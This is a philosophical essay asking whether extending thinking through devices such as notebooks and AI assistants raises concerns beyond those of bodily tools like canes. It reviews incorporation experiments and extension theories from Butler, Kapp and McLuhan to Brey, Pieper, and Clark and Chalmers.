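# Does extending thinking through machines raise concerns that extending the body with tools does not?

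## How a tool extends the body, and what the question asks

In the philosophy of technology, extension means using something outside the body that adds to what a person can do, perceive or think. The usual example is a blind person's cane. The cane has no nerves and touches its user only at the handle, yet a practised user feels the kerb at the far end and hardly notices the handle. Longo, Forde and colleagues (2026), in *Precise tactile localization on tools in two dimensions*, trace the example to Descartes in 1637. They also quote William James's similar observation from 1890 that a draughtsman seems to perceive at the point of the pencil and a surgeon at the end of the knife.

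Since the nineteenth century, writers such as Ernst Kapp and Marshall McLuhan have described technology as an extension of the human body. Since 1998, some philosophers have argued for cognitive extension, the claim that an external resource such as a notebook or a phone can be part of a person's thinking and not only an aid to it. If they are right, a phone may raise concerns that a cane does not, or it may raise familiar concerns in a new setting. Deciding between these possibilities requires a fairly exact account of how tools extend the body.

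With practice, the cane user comes to act and perceive through the tool instead of attending to it, a change called incorporation. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty gave the best-known description in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945). He argued that a blind man used to his cane stops perceiving it as an object for its own sake, and its tip becomes a place where he senses. The man locates the kerb by habit, without calculating its position from the length of the cane and the angle of his wrist. Merleau-Ponty thought of habit as a kind of knowledge that the body has.

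Martin Heidegger had made a related point about a hammer in *Being and Time* (1927). A carpenter who is hammering well attends to the nail and the half-finished shelf, and stops noticing the hammer. He notices it again when the head works loose or the hammer is too heavy for the job. Don Ihde, an American philosopher who drew on both men, called this pattern an embodiment relation, in which a person perceives the world through the technology, as with spectacles. He contrasted it with reading a thermometer, where a person looks at the instrument and learns that it is cold outside without feeling the cold. A tool is transparent in use when its user does not notice it while working with it. Ihde thought this transparency is never complete, because every tool strengthens some features of the world and weakens others. A cane, for example, conveys the hardness of a pavement but very little of its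 warmth.

Whether an object extends the body depends more on how it is used than on how it was designed. Steinert (2016) remarks in *Taking Stock of Extension Theory of Technology* that someone could feel their way along a wall with a book. The book would then extend the senses much as a cane does.

### What changes in the user

These descriptions of experience leave open whether the nervous system changes too. *Against cortical reorganisation*, a critical review, recounts a 1911 lecture in which Henry Head and Gordon Holmes proposed that the brain's representation of the body can include any object that matters for a person's movements. Later researchers call the representation that guides movement the body schema.

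For *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones*, Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura (1996) trained macaques to pull in distant food with a rake and recorded neurones in a region of the cortex where signals from touch and sight converge. Many of these neurones responded both to touch on the hand and to things seen near it. While the animals used the rake, the neurones' visual receptive fields (the parts of space in which a visible object makes them fire) came to include either the whole length of the rake or the whole area the animal could now reach. Japanese macaques do not normally use tools in the wild, and *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction*, a later account by the same research group, says the necessary training takes two weeks. According to the review *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture*, the change in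 the receptive fields faded when the monkey fetched the food with its hand instead.

A field that follows the rake fits the idea of a longer hand, but a field that fills the reachable area could simply reflect what the animal can now get at. Iriki and colleagues wrote only that their findings may be the neural counterpart of a hand schema that has come to include the tool.

In *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema* (2009), Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues looked for a similar change in human movement. Volunteers reached for and grasped a block with the bare hand, then with a 40 cm mechanical grabber, then with the bare hand again, while infrared markers tracked their movements. In the first experiment, with 14 people, the bare hand reached a lower top speed after grabber use, reached it later, and took longer to complete the movement. The opening and closing of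 the fingers did not change. A second experiment with 18 people reproduced five of the six changes, and the changes also appeared when people pointed at the block, which they had not practised with the tool. To test whether fatigue was the cause, the team had 17 other people do the training with a 300 g weight on the wrist, equal to the weight of the grabber, and found no change.

The fourth experiment tested whether people treated their arm as longer after using the grabber. The experimenters touched 12 blindfolded people on the elbow, wrist or middle fingertip of the right arm, and each person pointed with the left hand to the place above the touch. After using the grabber, they placed the elbow and fingertip further apart than before. The slower reaching fits this result. Martel, Cardinali and colleagues (2016) point out in *Tool-use* that when people with naturally long arms reach, their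 hands also have a lower top speed and get to it later.

In The Scientist's *Tool use alters brain's map of body*, the neuroscientist Michael Arbib questioned this interpretation. He suggested that people who have just put down a tool move more slowly because they are less confident. Cardinali replied that her volunteers could use the grabber from the first trial, so they had no learning to undo. Arbib's second objection is harder to dismiss. He argued that the pointing test might have shown a changed sense of the space around people rather than of their arm.

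Later experiments removed sight from the training. Martel, Cardinali and colleagues (2019), in *Somatosensory-guided tool use modifies arm representation for action*, reported a change in the arm's representation when touch and the sense of position guided the tool. *Tool-Use Training Induces Changes of the Body Schema in the Limb Without Using Tool* reported that blindfolded people who had searched for an object with a cane afterwards judged distances between touches on the forearm to be longer. After they had walked with the cane, the effect spread to the hand and calf. A change in felt distances on the skin is difficult to explain by a change in the space outside it, though this does not fully answer Arbib.

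### Feeling along a rod

The grabber experiments concern action, but the cane is mainly a tool for sensing. A group in Lyon studied sensing with wooden rods in *Sensing with tools extends somatosensory processing beyond the body* (Miller, Montroni and colleagues, 2018). In six experiments, most with ten people each, participants held a rod and had to say where along its length it had touched an object. They did this very well, and not only at the tip. According to *Tools*, a press release from Inserm, the French medical research institute behind the work, they were as accurate as they were at locating taps on their own arms.

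The explanation lies partly in the physics of the rod. A rod that strikes something vibrates in several standing waves at once, which engineers call modes. Its displacement at place x and time t is the sum

u(x, t) = Σ aₙ(t) · wₙ(x),

where wₙ(x) is the fixed shape of the nth wave along the rod and aₙ(t) is its strength, which rises and falls and then dies away. A blow at a point where a wave has zero height does not set that wave going, and a blow where the wave is tallest sets it going most strongly. Each place on the rod therefore produces its own mixture of waves. The frequencies depend on the material and length of the rod, but the shapes of the waves and the ratios between the frequencies do not, and a tighter grip alters little except the lowest wave. So a person can locate a blow on a rod that he or she has never handled before. Vibration sensors in the skin of the hand, the Pacinian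 corpuscles, pick up the mixture.

People did better when they brought the rod down on the object themselves than when something struck the rod. This was partly because they loosened their grip just before contact, which made the vibrations last longer. They could not do this when they did not see the blow coming.

A follow-up, *Somatosensory Cortex Efficiently Processes Touch Located Beyond the Body* (Miller, Fabio and colleagues, 2019), measured how fast this works. Sixteen people each held a one-metre rod and, without practice or feedback, judged whether two taps on it had landed in the same place. On average they were right 96.4 per cent of the time. The team recorded their brain activity from the scalp. Neurones respond more weakly to a repeated feature, so a weaker response to a second tap in the same place shows that the brain has by then registered the place. The weakening began about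 50 milliseconds after contact, in the cortical areas for touch and movement. When ten of the participants were then tapped on the forearm, the effect began almost equally soon after contact and spread to nearly the same regions.

Two parts of incorporation, perceiving through a tool and moving as if the tool had lengthened the arm, apparently rely on different signals. Miller and colleagues tested a woman who had lost the sense of position in her right arm but kept light touch. She located taps on the rod correctly 77 per cent of the time with that arm and 72 per cent with the other. In the grabber work, Cardinali, Brozzoli and colleagues (2016), in *Proprioception Is Necessary for Body Schema Plasticity*, studied a patient who had also lost the sense of position in the right arm. After three sessions over two years, they concluded that the change in arm movements does depend on that sense.

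Miller and Farnè (2024), in *Extending Tactile Space With Handheld Tools*, re-analysed all eight of their group's rod experiments and found that people locate touch on a held tool almost perfectly. The newest experiment, by Longo and colleagues, found lower accuracy. Twenty people held a wooden board 23 cm square and pointed out, on a picture of it, which of 36 places an experimenter had tapped. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.84 across the width of the hand but only 0.43 in the direction the hand points. Both scores are well above chance, and a second experiment with 18 people gave the same pattern. The lower score is far below the accuracy of skilled cane use, although these people held the board still and did not explore with it. Earlier studies had found that people locate taps on a tabletop very poorly when the hand merely rests on it, so a firm hold on the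 object seems to matter.

However, Alessandro Farnè, the senior author of the Lyon studies, told Scientific American that no participant thought the tool had become part of the body (*The Brain Senses Touch beyond the Body*). He describes the finding as a reuse of processes that normally serve the skin. Reuse alone would not count as brain reorganisation under the test in *Against cortical reorganisation*, which requires an area to take on a qualitatively new function.

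### The dispute over the space around the body

Many researchers have held a stronger view than either of these, though it has held up less well: that tool use extends peripersonal space, the zone immediately around the body, which the brain handles differently from space further away. *Tool use moves the peri-personal space from the hand to the tip of the tool* lays out three possibilities distinguished by the psychologist Nicholas Holmes. On the extension hypothesis, the zone grows along the entire tool. On the addition hypothesis, it comes to include the tool's working end as well as the area around the hand, but not the stretch between them. On the projection hypothesis, it moves from the hand to the working end.

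Researchers often test this by having people hold a long tool in each hand and report which finger felt a small vibration, while lights flash near the handle, the shaft or the tip. Lights in a position that conflicts with the vibration disturb the answers, most strongly where the brain links sight and touch most closely. After tasks that involve the tips, lights there disturb people more than lights at the middle of the shaft. This suggests that tools do not stretch the zone evenly, since the disturbance would then be about the same along the whole tool.

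Holmes reanalyzed data from seven experiments that used this method, one of them unpublished. The results broadly confirmed that tool use does not literally extend peripersonal space, but the effects were small and the experiments had little statistical power. He doubted that the method could settle the question either way. Attention could instead explain some of the positive results. People who hold one tool pay more attention to lights on that side, and in tests with 120 people this difference disappeared when they held a tool in each hand.

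Later research has not settled the question. *Tool use moves the peri-personal space from the hand to the tip of the tool* supports projection. But in recordings of brain activity, responses to near and far stimuli became more alike after 20 minutes of reaching with a 145 cm rake, as extension predicts. In *Extending peripersonal space representation without tool-use*, Serino, Canzoneri and colleagues (2015) extended peripersonal space without a tool, so an enlarged zone does not by itself show that a tool enlarged it. In Holmes, Martin and colleagues' *Do sounds near the hand facilitate tactile reaction times*, four experiments and a meta-analysis gave mixed support even for the basic effect of nearness to the hand, and suggested that the effect is small.

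The grabber and rod results do not depend on the light-and-vibration method, so this dispute does not affect them. It seems safe to say that a tool can change how its user moves and let the user feel contact at its far end. It is much less certain that a tool changes a map of the surrounding space.

### What keeps a hand tool under control

Tools such as canes cause little public concern, even though people who stop noticing a tool may be less likely to check it. Four ordinary features of hand tools explain most of this lack of concern, though each has exceptions even among simple tools.

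Movement and feedback are immediate. The tip of the cane moves when the hand moves, and the brain registers contact at the tip in about a twentieth of a second, so the user can correct a movement while making it. An arrow lacks this immediacy once it leaves the bow, and a snare never has it, because it closes on whatever steps into it while its owner is asleep. The user must also be able to feel the feedback, so a person who has lost feeling in the hand gets little from even the best cane.

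People can usually see or feel the errors they make with a tool. A carpenter who misses the nail sees the dent or feels it in the thumb. A cane reveals errors less well than its reputation suggests, because it sweeps the ground and gives no warning of a branch at head height. In the last of their six rod experiments, Miller and colleagues secretly replaced half of the rod's wooden core with soft foam. Participants touched only the wooden part, and they could not tell where a blow had landed on the foam part. The grabber caused a milder error. People misjudged their own forearm after using it, although they still grasped objects as accurately as before.

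A hand tool has no aims of its own, but some of its maker's aims remain in its design, as a left-handed person finds with ordinary scissors. *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties* (Brey, 2000) discusses a book by the philosopher David Rothenberg, who held that artifacts also modify their users' intentions and give rise to new ones. He thought hand tools do this least, because they let people carry out what they already intend, while roads and buildings impose an order of their own. Even a hand tool can prompt new intentions, though, as when someone buys a drill and then looks for things to hang on the wall.

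Finally, the user can put the tool down. A grabber's effect on the arm continues after the user does so, and Cardinali and colleagues still measured this effect in sessions that ran for 10 to 15 minutes afterwards. A blind man can put down his cane only in a weaker sense, since dropping it halfway across a road would be dangerous.

### Cane, notebook, assistant

Suppose a woman with poor sight is going to a clinic she has never visited. She uses a cane to find kerbs and steps, and she has written the address in large letters in a notebook. She asks the AI assistant on her phone which bus to take and where to get off. The notebook and the assistant are extenders, which are external elements coupled to her thinking. The assistant is an AI extender because it uses artificial intelligence. We can leave open for now whether such things are literally part of her thinking, as Andy Clark and David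 Chalmers claimed in 1998 about the notebook of an imaginary man called Otto.

The notebook already lacks some of the checks that keep the cane reliable. If she copies the house number wrongly on Monday, the page looks normal, and she doesn't discover the mistake until she reaches the wrong door on Thursday. Someone else could also have changed the entry before then. In Ihde's terms, the notebook is closer to the thermometer than to the spectacles, because she has to look at it and read it. Still, the notebook does nothing while it is shut, and she can inspect every page.

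The assistant is harder to classify. It answers at once, but the feedback is slow, because she cannot tell a wrong bus number from a right one until the bus turns off her route. The company that runs the program can change it between questions and may have its own reasons to favour some answers. She cannot inspect it as she can the notebook. She can switch the phone off, but she will not have learned the route.

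In this comparison, an extension is safe if using it does not harm the user or anyone else, whether through a defect, a mistake or another person's interference. The user has control if she can decide what the extension does, notice when it goes wrong, correct it and stop using it. Writers on AI often use "control" differently, to mean a developer's hold over an AI system. An extension can offer safety without control, or control without safety. A sharp chisel gives its user plenty of control but is not very safe, while the assistant's user may get to the clinic safely every time with almost no control over how the assistant picks her bus.

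People who discuss extended thinking often raise four problems. Users may accept what an extender delivers without checking it. Other people may read or change it. Users may lose the ability that the extender replaces, and it may become unclear who is responsible for the result. Comparing an AI assistant only with a cane is a poor way to assess these problems, because the cane differs in two respects: it extends the body rather than thinking, and it is a stick rather than a networked computer. A powered prosthesis also extends the body but may run on software, so a problem it shares with the assistant probably has to do with the machinery.

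A concern about extended thinking can go beyond the concerns about bodily tools in three ways. It is new in kind if bodily tools do not raise it at all. This is the strongest claim and the easiest to refute, since one good counterexample among bodily tools is enough. It is greater in degree if bodily tools raise it too, but more weakly. Showing this requires a scale that applies to both, such as how long an error stays hidden or how many people a single alteration reaches. It is overlooked if bodily tools also raise it but older accounts of technology missed it.

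The rod with the foam half is relevant to this last possibility. An experimenter tampered with the rod, and the people holding it, who did not know, lost part of what they could normally feel through it. So someone can interfere with an extension that involves no computer. If most of the concerns turned out to be of this sort, the older theories of bodily extension would be at fault, and the step from extending the body to extending thinking would matter less than it seems to.

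## Technology as an extension of the human being, from Butler and Kapp to Brey

The older accounts of technology discussed much more than sticks and rakes, so they may not have missed these concerns. The English novelist Samuel Butler presented two opposed views of machines in *Erewhon* (1872), a satire about a remote country that has got rid of most of its machinery. A treatise called "The Book of the Machines" had persuaded the inhabitants to destroy everything they had invented in the previous 271 years.

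The treatise warns that machines will become conscious and take over. It argues that their having little consciousness now doesn't rule this out, because a mollusc has little too, and machines improve far faster than animals or plants. But much of its case doesn't depend on consciousness. It points to the stokers and miners who already spend their lives feeding engines. It also claims that if people lost all their machines, and the knowledge of how to make more, they would die out within six weeks. On this argument, people would lose control gradually, without any rebellion by the machines, as they came to depend on things that need constant service.

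Another Erewhonian writer replies that machines are only limbs outside the body. A spade, he says, lengthens a man's forearm, and its iron plate serves as his hand. Other animals' limbs are all part of their bodies, but many of ours are detached and kept in different places. He also says that a man's memory goes in his pocket-book, which treats an extension of thinking as a limb 126 years before Clark and Chalmers wrote about Otto's notebook. He counts a carriage, two horses and a coachman as limbs too, and concludes that only millionaires have the full set.

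In a later preface, Butler traced the idea of machines as limbs to a newspaper article he had written, and said it led him to the theory in his book *Life and Habit* (1877). So he took the idea seriously, but it also raises concerns. Its defender in the novel worries that machines shelter people from competition and that the body may dwindle as a result. Limbs also cannot be set aside the way a carpenter sets aside a hammer, and a society that would die in six weeks without its machines cannot give them up either.

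### Kapp: hooks, bowls and telegraph cables

Five years later Ernst Kapp turned the comparison between tools and organs into a theory in *Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (1877). Kapp was a German geographer and a keen reader of Hegel. Esposito recounts in *En el principio era la mano* (2019) that he fled to Texas in 1849 after a trial for sedition over an essay against despotism, farmed there in a small German colony, and returned to Germany in 1865. Frontier life encouraged his interest in how tools relate to human anatomy.

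Kapp's central claim was that people unconsciously transfer the form and function of their organs to the things they make, a process he called organ projection. According to Esposito, Kapp thought that animals perceive the world without understanding it, whereas people come to understand things by handling and changing them. His argument starts with the hand, which is people's natural tool. The hammer, the first artificial tool, is a projection of the hand and arm, and many later tools develop from it.

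Kapp reasoned that a tool should look like an organ as well as do its work because the toolmaker wants to increase that organ's power, so the tool's proper form can only come from it. Brey lists some of Kapp's examples: the bent finger becomes a hook, the hollow of the hand becomes a bowl, and the arm and hand together become a rake, an oar or a shovel. Toolmakers don't normally plan the likeness, and often notice it only afterwards.

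Noticing it afterwards matters in Kapp's theory because people learn how their own bodies work by studying what they have made. Grigenti (2016), in *Ernst Kapp*, reads him as holding that people can become self-aware only in this way. In *Selections from Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (2018), an English translation of parts of the book, Kapp introduces projection with an exchange at a meeting in Berlin in the early 1860s. Carl Schultzenstein had said that human beings must invent their way of life, whereas animals follow instinct, and that human beings therefore create themselves and even shape their own bodies. Ferdinand Lassalle agreed and called this "absolute self-production" the most profound thing about humankind.

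Kapp therefore rejected the view, familiar since Descartes, that organisms are machines. He thought the organism was the original and the machine a copy. Esposito compares the older view to confusing a portrait of Louis XVI with the king.

The telegraph was Kapp's strongest case. He thought a telegraph cable was so like a nerve that he could drop qualifications such as "so to speak". The cables are the nerves of humanity, he wrote, and nerves are the cable installations of the animal body. He also treated language and the state as outward forms of human nature, so in 1877 his theory already covered communication and government as well as simple tools such as hooks and bowls.

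In Brey's summary, Kapp warned that technology serves the individual and the community only when it is a projection of human faculties. When people develop it merely to fit into a technological system with some higher purpose, he thought, it ends up limiting freedom, security and culture. This is a worry about control, since a machine can work perfectly and still serve the system instead of its user.

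Kapp's warning is hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory. If every artifact is a projection of an organ, no artifact can fail the test. Kapp could perhaps answer that a thing's purpose matters as well as its form, but then the likeness to organs adds little to the warning. His main claim raises another difficulty, because people who unconsciously model things on themselves do not fully know what they are building into them. Kapp treated this as a chance for self-knowledge, but it could just as well endanger whoever has to use the result.

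The twentieth-century philosopher Arnold Gehlen also linked tools to organs, but he admired the body less than Kapp did. He described the human being as a deficient creature that makes up for its weakness with technology. According to *Technology as a Strategy of the Human* (Pieper, 2024), he thought tools can reinforce, substitute for, relieve and even suppress organs. The idea that tools can suppress organs brings his account closer to Marshall McLuhan's worries.

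### McLuhan: numbness and leased senses

Kirkwood and Weatherby (2018), in *Operations of Culture*, find traces of Kapp in the work of McLuhan, a Canadian media theorist. Any influence was probably indirect, since Brey notes that McLuhan's main book on the subject does not refer to Kapp. McLuhan thought that artifacts amplify or speed up what human faculties already do, but unlike Kapp, he did not claim that they look like organs.

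McLuhan, in *Understanding Media* (1964), described extension as a historical sequence. In the mechanical age, people extended their bodies. Bows and knives extended hands, nails and teeth, clothing extended the skin, and the wheel extended the feet. Electric media then extended the central nervous system, because they took over storing and moving information. The last stage would be the technological simulation of consciousness, when the "creative process of knowing" would extend to all of human society. Brey omits "of knowing" when he quotes this sentence, which makes it less clear that McLuhan was writing about thought. McLuhan did not say whether the last stage would be good.

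McLuhan thought that each extension numbs the person who uses it. He took the explanation from two medical researchers, Hans Selye and Adolphe Jonas, who held that when the body cannot locate or avoid an irritation, it can protect itself by cutting off the organ or function concerned. They called this autoamputation. McLuhan applied the idea to the wheel. As writing and money sped up trade, people had more to carry, and they relieved the strain by transferring the work of their feet to the wheel. The wheel did that work so much more intensely that the nervous system could bear it only by blocking some perception.

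McLuhan found the same pattern in the myth of Narcissus. In his reading, Narcissus mistakes his reflection for another person rather than falling in love with himself. He becomes numb to everything else, including the nymph Echo, who tries to win him with fragments of his own speech. This numbness goes further than incorporation, because a practised cane user still knows whose hand is moving the cane, whereas Narcissus no longer realises that the image depends on him.

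McLuhan supports this mostly by analogy. He mentions the shock that follows a fall or a bereavement, and a dental device called audiac, with which patients turned up the noise in their headphones until they no longer felt the drill. These examples suggest that a shock or a strong stimulus can dull perception, but not that a wheel or a radio does so. "Amputation" also suggests that people lose the ability they extend, but McLuhan offers no measurements of what people can do unaided before and after they adopt a technology, which would be needed to show this.

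McLuhan also called people the servomechanisms of their extensions. A servomechanism is a device, such as power steering, that follows a signal and corrects its own movement to match. He thought people take on this role because they have to adjust themselves to a tool to use it. His examples were a man and his canoe, a cowboy and his horse, and an executive and his clock. At least the canoe and the horse extend the body, so he did not think the problem began with extended thinking. He then compared people to bees, because people help machines develop new forms much as bees fertilise plants. Butler's treatise on machines had made a similar comparison to argue that machines can reproduce even though they need our help.

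The canoe is a weak example of lost control, because a man who shifts his weight to suit it still decides where it goes. The clock is a better example, because it can change what the executive does all day, and he may have had no say in the timetable.

McLuhan's most concrete warning was about ownership. He wrote that once we surrender our senses and nervous systems to people who hope to profit by "taking a lease on our eyes and ears and nerves", we have no real rights left. He compared this to handing common speech to a private corporation, or giving a company a monopoly of the earth's atmosphere. He thought we had already leased our nervous systems to various corporations. McLuhan connected the danger with Narcissus, arguing that as long as people regard their extensions as independent of them, they will keep making the same mistake. The connection makes sense, since someone who does not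 think of a medium as part of himself has little reason to mind who owns it.

McLuhan's warning that we have no real rights left once others lease our senses and nervous systems comes close to the problem of interference by others. He applied it specifically to the senses and nervous system, and it would be odd to say the same of a man who rents a spade. However, the mass media of 1964 worked mostly in one direction. The owner of a television station could decide what millions of people saw and heard, but learned very little about any one of them. The owner of an AI assistant today can also receive what its user types.

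### From intentions to means

Later philosophers tried to say more exactly what technology extends. *Taking Stock of Extension Theory of Technology* distinguishes four answers: the human organism, the lived body and the senses, our intentions and desires, and our faculties and capabilities. Kapp and McLuhan fit best under the organism, and Merleau-Ponty's account of the cane fits under the lived body. Lawson (2017), in *Technology and the Extension of Human Capabilities*, instead sorts the main theories by emphasis, with Kapp stressing physical faculties, McLuhan cognitive ones and David Rothenberg the will. This description of Kapp is a little too narrow, since his account also covers telegraph cables and the state.

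Rothenberg's *Hand's End* (1993) starts from intentions. In Brey's account, a person who makes something imposes an intention on the world, and the artifact then carries that intention. The artifact can also change what its user wants. Rothenberg thought this process reinforces itself, because new means give people new priorities, and people then notice new gaps in what they own and fill them with further artifacts. *Taking Stock of Extension Theory of Technology* adds that some intentions depend on a particular technology, since nobody can propel subatomic particles without an accelerator.

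Rothenberg divided extensions into those of action and those of thought. He counted telescopes and telephones as extensions of thought, because they improve the senses, along with calculators, computers, number systems and language. He thought photographs and recordings extended memory. But he held that technology can extend a faculty only if people have a mechanical understanding of how that faculty works. He thought this ruled out judgement, morality and what he called the sense of place.

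Rothenberg's limit has held up less well than the rest of his account, because machines can now do tasks that we do not understand mechanically. Programs that learn from examples assess loan applications and medical scans, although nobody has written down exactly how a good loan officer or radiologist does it. Rothenberg could reply that such a program replaces someone's judgement and does not extend it. That distinction would be real, because a person who simply accepts the program's output may not have judged anything.

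Brey wanted a definition of extension without counterexamples, and he found many to the older definitions. Against Kapp he cited fishing nets, books, lighters, telephones and airplanes, none of which clearly resembles an organ. Any two things are alike in some respect, so comparing a fishing net to webbed fingers does little to support Kapp's view. Against McLuhan he cited electric light. People have no faculty that produces even a modest amount of light, so a lamp has nothing to amplify. Explosives, electromagnets and roads raise the same difficulty.

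McLuhan called electric light a medium without a message. He thought it makes no difference whether people use it for brain surgery or night baseball, because either way it changes the scale of human activity. A lamp helps people see at night by lighting the room, which no eye can do. Someone defending McLuhan against Brey might still say that the lamp extends the eye, but if "extends the eye" only means "helps someone see", McLuhan's claim is very close to Brey's own.

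Under Brey's Extension Thesis, all artifacts add to people's natural means of realizing their intentions, which are their bodily and mental faculties. An artifact no longer has to resemble an organ or do an organ's job to count as an extension. In Brey's example, someone who wants an apple ten feet up in a tree he cannot climb could get it with a long stick, a ladder or a chainsaw. The stick works like a longer arm, but no part of the body works like a chainsaw. Money and wedding rings also count as extensions, although they work only because people have agreed on what they stand for.

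Brey also distinguished three ways an artifact can contribute to an organ's function. A car replaces the legs during a journey. Clothing supplements the skin, which still regulates heat. A telescope enhances the eye by working with it, and is useless without it. The difference matters for loss of ability, because a person looking through a telescope still uses the eye to see, while a driver does not use the legs to walk. In a note, Brey adds that many artifacts relieve people of tasks they can do perfectly well, without necessarily doing them better or faster.

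Brey also applied his account to tools for thinking. He described a calculator and a skilled user as a single unit that performs the calculation, since the user depends on the device and the device depends on someone who knows which operations to perform and in what order. This is close to the later idea of cognitive extension, though Brey was not trying to determine where the mind ends.

The Extension Thesis avoids counterexamples because it is very broad. Anything that serves as a means to an end can count as an extension, so the thesis cannot by itself separate harmless extensions from dangerous ones.

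### Animals and people as extensions

Brey holds that living things can also be extensions. He points out that before water mills came into large-scale use in the eleventh century, animals and other people were the only reliable means of getting work done without doing it oneself. Whoever used them had to make them act on his intentions. Animal training does this through rewards and punishments, and Brey describes it as a way for a human being to impose his will on an animal.

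Other people can extend a person's thinking as well as his strength. Brey's example is a landlord who needs to know how many pounds of rice to plant in his paddy fields. If he can't work it out, he hires an expert, who extends his mental abilities just as the labourers who plant the rice extend his physical abilities. The extreme case is what the historian Lewis Mumford called the megamachine, a hierarchy of people, animals and equipment under an absolute monarch. Megamachines built pyramids and fought wars with what Brey calls "an almost corpselike obedience".

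Obedience becomes an issue because living extensions, unlike hammers, have aims of their own. An ox may stop in the middle of a furrow, and a hired expert may be careless or in the pay of the seed merchant. The landlord may not discover the expert's error until the seed runs out, because he hired the expert to do a sum he could not do himself. So even without computers, Brey's theory already includes an extension of thinking that can mislead its user and leave the mistake hidden for weeks.

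The expert's work is also an example of delegation, which means handing a whole task to another person or system that carries it out separately. The cane user delegates nothing, since the cane finds the kerb only while he is using it. Brey discusses a related example from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, in which a hotel owner wants the front door kept shut. She can close it herself, teach her guests to close it, hire a porter or fit a mechanical door closer. Brey comments that for her purposes it makes no difference whether the extension is human. It does make some difference to her control, though, because she can argue with a porter, and a porter can refuse or quit.

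The planters and the pyramid builders would describe the arrangement differently from the people they extend. A megamachine that obeys more reliably gives its monarch more control and everyone inside it less. Users can therefore have excellent control over an extension that is very unsafe for other people, some of whom may be parts of it. A galley, which extends the body of whoever commands it, is an example of this, though a cane is not.

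### Lawson's capabilities and Pieper's objection

Lawson also rejected the idea that technology directly extends a person's organs or faculties. He thought it extends human capabilities, and he wanted this to distinguish technology, at least partly, from other artifacts. Pieper explains how the distinction works in an earlier article by Lawson. People enrol an artifact, or draw it into their activities, to use its intrinsic causal powers. A petrol engine has such powers because it runs without any social agreement. A dollar bill also extends what its owner can do, but only through a social agreement, so Lawson does not count it as technology, while Brey's thesis covers both the engine and the bill.

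An AI assistant would be hard to classify this way. Its chips and cables work by physics, like the engine, but the user's access to them depends on an agreement that a company can end.

Pieper thinks the distinction fails even for the engine. An engine runs only while somebody supplies fuel and repairs it, and it exists only because many people cooperated to design and build it. Its powers therefore depend on social arrangements too, and they seem to be its own only when one looks at the engine alone and for a short time.

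Pieper's larger complaint is that the word "extension" suggests that technology is a strategy humans in general use to deal with nature, and hides the cases in which it is a strategy of some people over others. He draws on theories of technological fetishism, which start from Marx's idea that relations between people can look like properties of things. The anthropologist Alf Hornborg, for example, argues that machines in rich countries seem productive only because unequal terms of trade bring in cheap labour, land and energy from poorer ones. If he is right, extending one person's abilities may depend on reducing someone else's. Pieper cites critics who make a similar point about AI's energy use and the badly paid people who label its data.

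Pieper also uses a calculation by the social critic Ivan Illich. If the hours an owner works to pay for a car, its fuel, insurance and taxes count as travel time, the car averages less than 6 km per hour, barely faster than walking. Pieper grants that this leaves out the owner's ability to reach relatives 300 km away in three hours. To explain how both can be true of the same car, he adapts the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's definition of technology as a "functioning simplification". A technology encloses a chain of causes that works reliably, and nobody has to understand or agree about the rest. For example, a person can turn on a light by pressing a switch, without any discussion. When airport workers strike and flights stop, travellers learn that the chain also depended on the workers' agreement.

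This objection seems right about Lawson but too sweeping about the tradition. Pieper writes that extension theories do not ask whether one person's gain is another's loss. Yet Butler's joke about millionaires, McLuhan's leased senses and Brey's megamachine all concern the power of some people over others. Brey also observes that jeans extend the wearer's skin while their logo serves the manufacturer's wish to sell more jeans. Pieper concedes that treating so many authors together risks oversimplifying them. But he is partly right about Brey, who builds his thesis around one user with one set of intentions, admits that this is a simplification, and brings in other people only afterwards.

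Pieper partly exempts primitive tools, and his main examples are engines, cars and AI. Someone who cuts a walking stick from a hedge depends on hardly anyone, but dependence on distant people apparently grows with the complexity of a device, whether it extends the body or thinking.

### The worries about control

These authors touched on all four of the problems that people now raise about extended thinking, in very different depth.

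| Problem | Worries they stated | What they left undeveloped |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked trust | McLuhan: extensions numb their users, who stop recognising them as their own | How a user could notice a wrong result, and how soon |
| Interference by others | McLuhan: private owners can lease our senses. Kapp: technology can serve a system instead of a person. Pieper: "extension" hides the power of some people over others | How an outsider could read or change one particular person's extension |
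| Loss of ability | Butler: people might not survive without machines, and their bodies may dwindle. McLuhan: extension works like amputation | Which abilities decline, by how much, and whether they return |
| Unclear responsibility | Brey: other people, whose obedience someone has to secure, can be extensions | Who answers for a mistake that the extension makes |

These writers gave responsibility the least attention. McLuhan mentioned it, but he thought electric media made people more aware of their responsibilities, because action and reaction now happened almost at the same time. Brey's example of the landlord and his expert would have made a good test case, but Brey used it only to show that a person can be an extension.

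The table also shows that most of these problems already appear in the older accounts, usually in a sentence or two and without evidence. Those accounts did not limit the problems to thinking, since Butler's stokers and Brey's pyramid builders did bodily work.

None of the main theories covered only the body, and some theorists would have drawn the line between extending the body and extending thinking in a different place. McLuhan grouped the senses with the nervous system rather than the body, and Rothenberg counted telescopes as extensions of thought. A cane is mainly a tool for sensing, so on their classification it would belong with the notebook and the phone rather than the spade and the car. It therefore makes more sense to compare particular devices than to contrast an old theory of the body with a new theory of the mind.

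They were also vague about what it takes for something to extend thinking. McLuhan described the telephone as a long-distance ear, and Butler said a man's memory was in his pocket-book, but neither explained what would make his description literally true.

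## How thinking can extend into external systems

More than a century after Butler's remark about the pocket-book, Clark and Chalmers (1998) gave an argument for the idea. In *The Extended Mind*, they tried to say when a notebook would literally be part of someone's memory. A note at the start says their names appear in order of belief in the main claim, so Clark was apparently more convinced than Chalmers.

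"The Extended Mind," by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, begins with the computer game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into gaps. The player can rotate a shape mentally or press a button to rotate it on the screen. The paper cites measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who found that rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds mentally but about 300 on the screen, including about 200 to select the button. Players often pressed the button to find out whether a shape would fit, as well as to put it in position. Kirsh and Maglio called this kind of checking an epistemic action, meaning an action that changes the world to help someone think.

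Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. Using the implant seems to count as thinking, just as imagining the shape turning does. But the implant and the button do the same computation. The obvious difference is that the implant is inside the skull, and the dispute is about whether that matters.

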